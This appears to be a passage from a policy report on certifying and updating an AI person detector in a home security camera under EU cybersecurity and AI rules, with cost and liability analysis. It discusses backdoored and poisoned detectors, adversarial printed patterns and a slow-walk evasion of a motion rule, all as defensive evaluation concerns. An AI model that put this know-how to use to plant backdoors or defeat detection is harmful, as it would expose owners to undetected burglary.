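A vendor that neglects these duties gets up to 30 days to correct the failure. The certification body can then suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, or withdraw it. With the national authority's approval, a suspension can last up to a year in total. During a suspension the certificate remains formally valid, but the vendor must tell its customers and publish the reasons.

National authorities must also check at least 4% of certificates every year, which they choose by risk. Random selection at 4% a year would give a certificate about an 18% chance of a check in five years (1 − 0.96^5), but a home camera's chance could be higher or lower depending on its risk.

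### How cars, medical devices and AI systems handle change

Most other regulators that have faced this problem require the vendor to plan its changes in advance, but they differ on who has to approve the plan.

UN Regulation 156 requires road vehicle manufacturers to hold a certificate for their software update management systems, valid for up to three years. The EU has applied this to all new cars since July 2024. For each update, the manufacturer records the old and new versions, checks that the update suits the vehicles that will receive it, and assesses whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer goes back to the authority. If not, it ships the update and keeps the record. The approved software has an identification number that inspectors can read from the car, and this number changes when the approval changes. If an over-the-air update fails, the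 car must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state.

In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the planned modifications, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and how updates reach users. A change that follows the plan needs no new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

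The EU's AI Act applies similar logic to high-risk systems. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that alters its intended purpose, or one that affects its compliance and that the provider didn't foresee in the first assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Depending on the type of system and the standards applied, the provider may carry out the first assessment itself, so it is possible that no outsider ever approves the planned changes.

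Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or changes the intended purpose that the vendor assessed. An update can also be substantial if it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of cybersecurity risk, according to the online copy of the Act at Springlex (2024). A security update that lowers the risk and doesn't change the intended purpose isn't substantial. The vendor itself decides whether a modification is substantial.

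### Five changes to the camera

The table applies these rules to a camera whose EUCC certificate covers the detector and the claim that it alerts the owner on at least 90% of visits. The AI Act would matter only if the camera also recognised faces. The rules for cars and medical devices don't apply to the camera, but they show how another regulator would treat the same change.

| Change | EUCC | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act (if high-risk) | Car rules, by analogy | FDA rules, by analogy |
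|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for a memory error | Major if the error was exploitable; may ship at once if critical and the certificate includes a patch procedure | Not substantial | Not substantial unless it affects compliance | Manufacturer assesses and records it | Usually no new application |
| Threshold moved from 0.6 to 0.7 | Probably major, unless predetermined | Substantial if it raises the risk | Exempt if planned | Counts as an update; authority involved if it affects the approved function | Allowed within the plan |
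| Detector fine-tuned on new pictures | No specific rule; probably major | Substantial if it raises the risk | Exempt if planned | As above | Allowed within the plan |
| Replacement model from another supplier | Major | Substantial if it raises the risk or changes the purpose | Probably substantial | New or extended approval likely | Probably a new application |
| Learning on the device | No provision | No provision | Exempt within limits fixed in advance | Not an update, because no package arrives | Possible if the plan covers it |

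The clearest conflict is over security patches. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the vendor to fix vulnerabilities without delay and treats the fix as routine. Under EUCC, the certificate may not cover the patched camera until the laboratory has reviewed the fix. A vendor should obey the law and ship the patch. But if it relied on the certificate for its presumption of conformity, the patched cameras it sells no longer match the certified version. The law and the scheme would work together better if a certificate with an approved patch procedure kept its legal effect during the review.

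A new threshold is the easiest change to approve in advance, because raising the threshold can only remove alerts and lowering it can only add them. If the laboratory counts missed visits at 0.7 and false alerts at 0.5, and the camera passes both tests, it would also pass both at every threshold in between. This holds even for the printed patterns, since a pattern that fails to hide a visitor at 0.7 can't hide the same visitor at 0.6. The vendor could therefore declare the range from 0.5 to 0.7 a predetermined minor change and adjust the threshold within it without further approval.

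There is no such shortcut for fine-tuning. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, what matters is whether the retrained detector increases the risk, and the vendor can only find out by attacking it. A vendor that doesn't run the attack can say in good faith that it knows of no increase. A substantial modification would also bring older cameras fully under the Act, which gives the vendor a reason to call every new model a security update.

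Learning on the device is the hardest case. If each camera adjusts to its owner's corrections, after a month no two cameras are the same and none matches the certified one. Huawei avoided the problem for MindSpore by assuming that developers never retrain a model in use. A burglar could also exploit this learning by walking past the house every day until the owner tires of the alerts and marks them as false, which teaches the camera to ignore him. Of the five sets of rules, only the AI Act and the FDA's plans clearly provide for such a product, and both depend on limits the manufacturer sets in advance.

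The five-year certificate can also expire years before the five-year support period ends. If a certificate ran from January 2028 to January 2033, a camera sold in its last month would need security updates until the end of 2037 or later. The certificate would be expired for nearly all of that time, unless the vendor paid to renew it for a product it might no longer sell.

### An update process that a laboratory could certify

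The vendor could ask the laboratory to certify how it produces detectors, along the lines of ISO/IEC TS 9569 and the FDA's plans. A workable process for the camera might have these parts:

1. **Recorded data.** Every training picture has a known source, a date and a cryptographic fingerprint. The limit on pictures from any one outside source is a fixed number, not a percentage, because, as Souly and colleagues found, a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples.
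2. **Repeatable training.** The vendor publishes a fingerprint of the data and the training code, then takes its random numbers from a public source that it can't influence. An auditor can repeat the training and should get the same file.
3. **Regression tests.** The new detector runs on stored footage that the laboratory chose and keeps from the vendor's engineers.
4. **Attack tests.** The tester tries the old printed patterns, then spends two days making new ones against the new detector.
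5. **Limits on change.** The parameters may change, and so may the threshold within its tested range. The architecture, the model's supplier and the list of things it detects may not.
6. **Signing.** The signing system accepts a model file only with a complete record of the earlier steps.
7. **Staged release, monitoring and rollback.** One camera in a hundred gets the new model first, and the vendor can send them all back to the previous one.

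An average can hide a change that matters to some owners. Suppose the old detector missed 40 of 2,000 recorded visits and the new one misses 38. The new one may have fixed 22 of the old misses and added 20 of its own. If 15 of those 20 are visitors in wheelchairs, the new detector is worse for owners who receive such visitors. The process should therefore list the newly missed visits and set a limit for each group of visitors. Each group also has to be large enough, because 50 visits with no misses show only that the miss rate is below about 6%, by the 3/*n* bound.

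Repeated attempts also weaken the tests. A detector that misses exactly 10% of visits passes the 167-visit test from the draft security target about 4.8% of the time. If the vendor trains 20 such detectors with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.952^20, or about 63%. The process therefore has to count every attempt, including discarded models, and make the test stricter as the count grows.

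Each new detector should also be compared with the one the laboratory evaluated, not with last month's. If each version may miss half a percentage point more than the one before, a year of monthly updates could raise the miss rate by six points. Under EUCC, several minor changes can together count as a major one, but the rules don't say how many it takes.

The old printed patterns will make a new detector look more robust than it is, because their makers tuned them to the old one. If the old patterns stop working, the vendor has learned very little until somebody tunes new ones to the new detector. So the attack test needs two days of a person's work as well as an automatic script.

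A vendor can roll a camera back to an earlier model and still follow the basic security rule that the camera should refuse an old model, even one the vendor once signed. The vendor reissues the old parameters under a new version number with a fresh signature. The camera still accepts only higher version numbers and rejects forged or replayed files.

Monitoring will catch gross failures, such as one that cuts alerts from the first thousand cameras by a third overnight. But a burglar who gets past the detector causes no alert, so successful evasions don't appear in the figures. The vendor has to learn of those from owners, who will usually discover the miss only after a burglary.

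The laboratory would evaluate the process by watching one real update go through and by trying to get a bad one through. It could slip mislabelled pictures into the data, submit a detector that ignores people in red coats, or give the signing system a file with a missing test record. It would then return every year to repeat some of the work on a few randomly chosen updates. Under EUCC, the vendor would want the certification body to accept a detector as a predetermined minor change if it passes every step. The scheme's text doesn't rule this out. ENISA's *Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) give practical examples of minor and major changes, but they wouldn't bind a certification body that disagreed.

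Even so, under the scheme's definition a minor change must not adversely affect assurance, and a retrained detector may reduce it in ways that none of the tests cover. A certification body that reads this definition strictly would have to classify every retrained detector as a major change.

### What a certified process doesn't prove about the next model

With conventional software, a good process gives fairly good reason to trust the next patch, because a developer might change twenty lines, a colleague reads them, and the rest of the program stays the same. Fine-tuning can change every parameter, so confidence in the new detector comes almost entirely from the tests, which cover only the visits and attacks that somebody thought to include.

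A short track record of good updates is weak evidence that the next one will go well. If twelve monthly updates have all turned out well, and each had the same independent chance of going wrong, the same bound shows with 95% confidence only that this chance is below about 22%. After 60 monthly updates the limit falls to about 5%, which is quite good evidence, but by then a five-year certificate is expiring.

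Recording where training data came from doesn't guarantee that the data are clean. A record that 300 pictures came from a particular contractor helps investigators after an attack, but it doesn't establish that the contractor labelled them honestly. Repeatable training rules out a vendor cheating with its random numbers, but it doesn't remove a backdoor from a licensed model that the vendor fine-tunes, because someone else trained the starting parameters.

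The process also can't protect owners from a vendor that decides to ship a backdoored detector, because the vendor controls the data, the staff and the signing key. One defence is to give the laboratory a second key and build the camera to refuse any model without both signatures. The laboratory would then be involved in every release, which brings back part of the delay that process certification was meant to remove. For monthly models, the laboratory could run its own hidden tests automatically and sign within a day or two. For an urgent patch to conventional code, the camera could accept the vendor's signature alone.

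A buyer would learn more if the vendor published the results of the process for each model. The certificate could give the date the laboratory examined the process, such as March 2028, and the vendor's website could show the miss rate, the newly missed visits and the outcome of the attack test for the version now on the camera. An owner could then see what the certificate can't show, for example that version 4.7 passed the test on stored footage but the vendor skipped the two-day attack test.

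## Comparing the burden on different suppliers

Testing every new model, making fresh attack patterns and paying a laboratory to audit the process all take money and staff. A ten-person company has little of either, and the volunteers behind an open-source detector may have none.

### What an evaluation costs

Current prices are hard to find, partly because each vendor negotiates its own with the laboratory, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The ranges below for EAL2 and EAL4 come from *Common Criteria Evaluations*, undated lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, which must predate September 2014 because they describe the old recognition rules. The figures for the Cyber Resilience Act come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal for the law.

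| Route | Cost | Duration | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, self-assessment | €18,400 a product on average | No estimate | European Commission |
| Cyber Resilience Act, outside assessment | €25,000 a product on average | No estimate | European Commission |
| France's fixed-time CSPN | About €30,000, or €42,000 with cryptography | About two months | ANSSI's person-days, at an assumed €1,200 a day |
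| Common Criteria EAL2 | $100,000–170,000 | 4–6 months | University of Texas at Austin |
| Common Criteria EAL4 | $300,000–750,000 | 1–2 years | University of Texas at Austin |

In Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco manager said that 10 to 18 months was common and that six would be ideal. The laboratory CCLab now advertises that an EAL4+ evaluation is possible within four months in *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months*. This marketing claim probably assumes that the vendor's documents are ready on the first day.

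Vendors incur much of the cost internally. ICCC's *Common Criteria Action Plan Day*, the programme of a 2026 workshop for developers, lists documentation, engineers' time, repeated rounds with the laboratory, rework after a badly drawn boundary, and maintenance. GAO adds that vendors raise their own costs by including functions that customers don't need in the security target. Vendors with experienced staff avoid many of these costs, but first-time vendors pay them while they learn the process. An analyst in FCW's *GAO* (2006) likewise said that large vendors already knew the process well and could afford millions of dollars for evaluations.

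### Who holds Common Criteria certificates

jtsec's *CC Statistics 2024* counts 382 products certified in 2024, down from 470 in 2023. (jtsec belongs to a group that sells evaluations, but anyone can check its figures against the public lists.) Five manufacturers, NXP, Samsung, STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Thales, account for 128 of the 382, or a third. NXP alone had 37, about three a month.

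The European Commission estimated that firms with fewer than 250 employees made up more than 99% of the EU's manufacturers of digital products in 2019 and earned about a third of the turnover. The certification figures don't give each vendor's size, so they can't show how many small firms took part. They also don't show that cost kept small firms out. Chip makers certify heavily because banks and governments require it, while few buyers of household cameras ask for it.

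Certificates are just as concentrated by product type. The Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List* showed 1,786 current certificates in July 2025. Of these, 712 were for chips and smart cards, 252 for multi-function devices such as office printers and 238 for network equipment. Only two were for biometric systems, the category closest to a camera with face recognition.

In 2024, 323 of the 382 certified products fit an existing protection profile. The camera would be among the other 15%. The American scheme NIAP (2023) tells vendors that evaluation against a profile is faster, cheaper and more predictable. If that is right, a vendor with a new kind of product pays more partly because the product is new.

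France issued 74 certificates in 2024, the United States 73, the Netherlands 69 and Germany 43. Certificates are counted by the location of the certification body, and the vendor may have been on another continent. EU countries issued about 59%. Digital Watch's *European Commission launches EU cybersecurity certification scheme for ICT products* cites an ENISA estimate that half of the world's Common Criteria laboratories are in Europe, which is consistent with that share. A European start-up therefore has laboratories nearby, regardless of what they charge.

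EUCC has started slowly. sec-certs' *Data* contained 36 EUCC certificates on 8 June 2026, more than fifteen months after certification bodies could first issue them. jtsec was due to present its 2026 statistics in Rome on 29 September. The announcement of the talk, ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), asks whether EUCC has changed the number of certificates and whether manufacturers are giving priority to the Cyber Resilience Act instead, but it gives no totals.

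### What the Cyber Resilience Act costs a small firm

The European Commission estimated that developing a digital product costs about €140,000. For a product with no security features, secure development would add 30.5%, or €42,700, and documentation and reporting another 9%, or €12,600. Self-assessment would add €18,400, bringing the added cost to €73,700. To recover this, a vendor that sells 500 cameras would need about €147 from each, while one that sells five million would need about 1.5 cents.

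These figures are rough. The 30.5% is the midpoint of a range from 19% to 42% that the Commission took from a doctoral dissertation, and its survey on costs had 24 responses. The Commission said it could not verify the estimates and had made little use of them. It also had trouble reaching small firms, and only 14 small and medium-sized companies answered its public consultation. Most of the five "small" companies strongly disagreed that the rules would put smaller manufacturers at a disadvantage, but five answers are weak evidence.

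ENISA's *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026) covers 194 small and medium-sized organisations surveyed in February and March 2026. Documentation and conformity assessment were the most common worries, each chosen by 128 respondents, and 142 wanted financial support. Only 24% did any threat modelling, which should lead a camera maker to consider the patterned jacket. Among companies with fewer than ten employees, 57% had nobody responsible for cybersecurity.

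ENISA warns that the respondents were volunteers and probably better prepared than most. The sample supports this, since 23% had already put a product through a scheme such as the Common Criteria. The typical ten-person company is likely to be less prepared.

### Four sources for the same detector

If the camera company doesn't train its own person detector, it can license one from a large vendor with certification staff or from a start-up, use an open-source model, or send its pictures to a model on someone else's server. In every case it is the manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, because it sells the camera under its own name.

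| Source of the detector | Who would hold a certificate | Evidence the source can supply | Who is liable to an injured owner in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vendor | The vendor for the detector, the camera company for the camera | A package prepared once for all customers | Both |
| Start-up | Usually the camera company alone | Full training records, if anyone kept them | Both, though the start-up may have no money |
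| Open-source project | The camera company | The code and model file, perhaps nothing on the training data | The camera company, if the project isn't commercial |
| Remote model | The camera company for the camera | An audit report on the service, and access for testing | Both, if the camera needs the service to work |

The large vendor can sell the same evidence to every customer, but it also has the strongest negotiating position. It can refuse to show its training records to a customer with ten employees, who can't easily go elsewhere if its detector is the best available.

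The start-up may be more willing to open its records, and a laboratory could even watch it repeat the training. But it has to prepare the evidence while its engineers build the product. If it has only two customers, each pays half the cost of the evaluation, either directly or through the product's price.

**The open-source project** gives a laboratory easy access to the code and the model, and outsiders can attack the detector without asking permission. But many projects publish the model without its training data, so outsiders can't check that data for poisoned pictures. The camera company also can't require volunteers to help with testing or documentation.

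The Cyber Resilience Act treats open-source developers leniently. Organisations that provide long-term support for a project without selling it, called stewards, need a security policy and must cooperate with authorities, but don't face fines. Manufacturers of open-source software in the "important" classes may assess it themselves, even without a harmonised standard, if they publish the technical documentation. A company selling open-source home automation software could use this rule. A camera probably can't qualify, because it includes hardware.

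Open-source software can pass a formal evaluation when somebody pays for it. The OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains a widely used open-source encryption library, reported the FIPS 140-3 validation of version 3.1.2 in 2025. It had 21 staff, earned all its revenue from commercial support contracts and finished the year close to break-even. Few person detectors are supported by a company like this. Selling support for profit can fund certification, but it may also make a project's developers manufacturers under the Act, which would give them new duties.

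**The remote model** is the hardest to fit into a product certificate. 28Digital's *EU Cyber Rules are Coming* tells small firms that the Act covers remote data processing, but the Act defines this narrowly. The processing counts as part of the camera if the camera company designed the software, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the camera can't perform one of its functions without it. A general image-recognition service that another company sells to everyone may therefore fall outside the definition, and the camera company would have to deal with it through its own risk assessment.

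Running the model remotely has security benefits. A burglar who takes the camera apart can't copy the model, and the provider can fix a weakness for every customer in an hour. However, because the provider can change the model at any time, a laboratory can't know that the version it tested is still in use. A contract could require the provider to keep a named version available and announce changes, but a small customer may not get those terms.

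### Who pays when the detector misses a burglar

The authorities deal with the camera company first. A manufacturer that breaks the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Licensing the faulty part from another company does not excuse the manufacturer if it failed to exercise due diligence over that part. If a detector's maker also sells it separately, the detector is itself a product under the Act, so its maker has duties too.

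Claims from owners fall under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, so an injured owner can claim the full amount from either. It also requires courts to consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed in that purpose, which seems to describe a security camera.

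Suppose a camera sends no alert when a burglar in a patterned jacket breaks a door and injures the owner. The owner could sue the camera company, which could then try to recover some of the money from the detector's supplier. If the supplier is a small software firm, the contract can validly rule this out. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the camera company has nobody to recover from. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so a company that builds it into a camera bears the liability itself.

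Coverage of stolen property is less certain. The directive covers property that is damaged or destroyed, and a manufacturer could argue that a stolen laptop is neither. The owner would also have to show that an alert would have prevented the loss.

A certificate doesn't protect either company from these claims, though its documents may help them show what they tested. If a product's technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult for the owner to prove, but a defect is likely, the directive also lets the court presume one, and the company then has to rebut it. A supplier that can't explain its detector has an advantage in a self-assessment but could be at a disadvantage in court.

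### Proving the same claim for a motion rule and a learned detector

A rival camera uses a conventional motion rule. It compares each picture with the one from a second earlier and sends an alert if at least 2% of the pixels have changed. Both vendors want to claim that their cameras alert the owner to visitors.

Under a basic label that relies on the vendor's declaration, such as one star in Japan or level 1 in Singapore, neither vendor has to prove this, so the burden on both is zero. A buyer cannot use the label to compare the two detectors.

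Under the Common Criteria, the difference is large if both vendors put their detectors inside the boundary. The evaluator can read the motion rule and work out where it fails. Suppose the picture is 320 pixels wide and 180 high, and a burglar in plain clothes takes up a block 60 pixels wide and 120 high. Moving sideways by *v* pixels in a second, the burglar covers a strip *v* pixels wide and uncovers another behind. The number of changed pixels is about

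2 × *v* × 120 = 240*v*

The rule needs 2% of 57,600 pixels, or 1,152, so it sends no alert if *v* is below 4.8. A burglar who takes more than 67 seconds to cross the picture therefore goes undetected. The evaluator can confirm this by walking slowly across the picture a few times. Because the attack needs no equipment or expertise, the camera would fail at every level.

The learned detector would probably catch the slow burglar, because it looks for a person in each picture. But no one can work out its weak points from its parameters. The draft test for it needs ten working days to make patterns, some days of trials to choose the best one, and 501 recorded walks. If the laboratory tries 20 patterns, the test takes about 13 working days and costs roughly €15,600 at the assumed rate of €1,200 a day.

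That extra cost is fair as long as it pays for equally strong evidence. The motion rule is cheap to examine because it is simple, but its vendor may have to accept other drawbacks. The rule could compare each picture with one of the empty path, so that the burglar changes 12.5% of the pixels at any speed, but clouds and headlights would then cause false alerts. Certification becomes unfair when one vendor has to test its detector and the other can leave its detector out.

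### When AI escapes scrutiny, and when nobody could comply

The simplest way for a supplier to avoid evaluation of its detector is to leave it outside the certification boundary. The supplier can also run the model on a remote server, because the security target can include the assumption that the server gives correct answers. Suppliers can avoid evaluation of conventional functions in the same ways, but buyers would notice if a certificate left out the login, whereas few would think to ask whether it covered the recognition of people.

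Other requirements are too strict. Suppose a public buyer requires proof that a camera's detector contains no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some models no efficient test could provide this proof, and a camera company that licensed the finished model can't repeat the training unless the supplier cooperates. Suppliers also can't meet a requirement that no printed pattern may ever fool the detector.

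Conventional software, such as a firewall, only has to withstand an attacker of a stated strength to be certified. A learned detector can meet requirements of that kind, such as the draft requirement on printed patterns.

The vendor can only partly meet the EAL4 requirement for a module-by-module design. It can describe each layer of the network and its inputs and outputs, but not what each parameter contributes to recognising a person. A certification body gets little security evidence from a description of the layers, but no vendor can write the more detailed description it might ask for.

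### Whether a high price is the price of assurance

Some of the cost can't be avoided, because subtle flaws such as the voltage glitch take skilled people weeks to find. The harm from an insecure camera doesn't depend on the size of its maker. In the European Commission's consultation, several respondents said that obligations should follow how critical the product is, whatever the company's size.

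On this view, a start-up that can't afford to have its camera tested can't afford to sell it safely, and an exemption would only shift the cost to its customers and other people. The general argument is supported by the Commission's estimates, which put the main compliance costs at about €29 billion and the savings from fewer incidents at €180–290 billion a year for businesses. Both figures rest on weak data, but even if the savings estimate were five times too high, the savings would exceed the costs within a year.

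This is a good argument for requiring tests but a weaker defence of the present price, since much of that price doesn't pay for anyone to attack the product. Suppose a laboratory charges €30,000, a secure camera passes at once, and an insecure one needs another €40,000 of repairs to pass. The insecure camera's vendor pays €40,000 more than the secure camera's vendor. Cutting the fee to €10,000 would preserve that difference and let more honest small firms afford certification, provided the laboratory still found the flaws.

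There is also little evidence that the most expensive evaluations are worth the extra money. In 2006 GAO found that nobody had measured the effectiveness of the American scheme. Fifteen of 18 federal agencies reported benefits, most often help with purchasing decisions, which is useful but is little evidence of better security. The sec-certs data don't settle the question either. High prices seem justified when they pay for more hours of skilled attack, and much less so when they pay for rewriting documents or repeating tests.

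### Remedies and their costs

**Reusing component certificates** helps most when many products share a part. At $135,000, the middle of the old range for EAL2, evaluating a detector costs about $3,400 per camera maker if forty use it and $67,500 if two do. Popular suppliers therefore gain more than new ones. A flaw in a shared part also affects more products, as happened with Infineon's key generator. The certificate wouldn't cover how the detector behaves behind a different lens, so each camera maker would still need a physical test. ICCC's 2026 programme included a proposal for "stackable certifications", which would use software bills of materials to speed up evaluations.

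Public subsidies are easy to understand and could be fairly cheap. Paying half of a €25,000 assessment for 1,000 small firms would cost €12.5 million. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires assessors to charge small firms lower fees but doesn't specify the reduction. Martel Innovate's *Cyber Resilience Act for SMEs* describes EU-funded projects that help these firms prepare. A subsidy would do more good if the scheme assigned the laboratories and a common fund paid them, as in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors. Money alone won't be enough for a firm that has nobody to write the documents.

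Shared test sets would spare each vendor from filming its own visitors. Filming 167 visits at each of ten doors in each of twelve conditions gives 20,040 visits. At two minutes each, that takes about 84 working days, or €100,000 at the laboratory's rate. Split among twenty vendors, that is about €5,000 each. An open-source project could submit its model file and get a comparable score without writing a security target. The organiser would have to keep the pictures secret and limit the number of attempts, and each detector would still have to be tested against new attacks.

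Fixed-time evaluation already attracts vendors. jtsec's *Common Criteria Statistics Report for 2022* (2023) reports that the company began 60 evaluations under LINCE, Spain's lightweight scheme, and only three under the Common Criteria. These figures cover one laboratory, but they suggest that many vendors choose the cheaper test when their customers accept it. The detector's 13 days would take about half of a 25-day CSPN evaluation, so the scheme would need to add them separately, as it adds ten days for cryptography. That would bring the total to 38 days, or about €45,600, and the vendor might still have to pay for another evaluation abroad.

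Duties on model suppliers would help with evidence that can't be obtained by paying for it. The AI Act already requires a supplier of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, with an exception for most free and open-source components. The EU could extend this to detectors in security products. A supplier would have to keep records of its training data, disclose known weaknesses and give the laboratory access, without necessarily showing anything to its customer. If this added 9%, the Commission's estimate for documentation, to a €140,000 project, it would cost €12,600.

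A start-up could probably meet this duty, but volunteers might stop publishing their models. The duty should therefore apply only to those who sell a model or charge for its use, and the camera company would remain responsible for a free one. A large supplier that refused to open its records to the laboratory would lose its customers among camera makers. Today, when a supplier refuses, the camera maker has to choose a worse detector or leave the good one out of its certificate.
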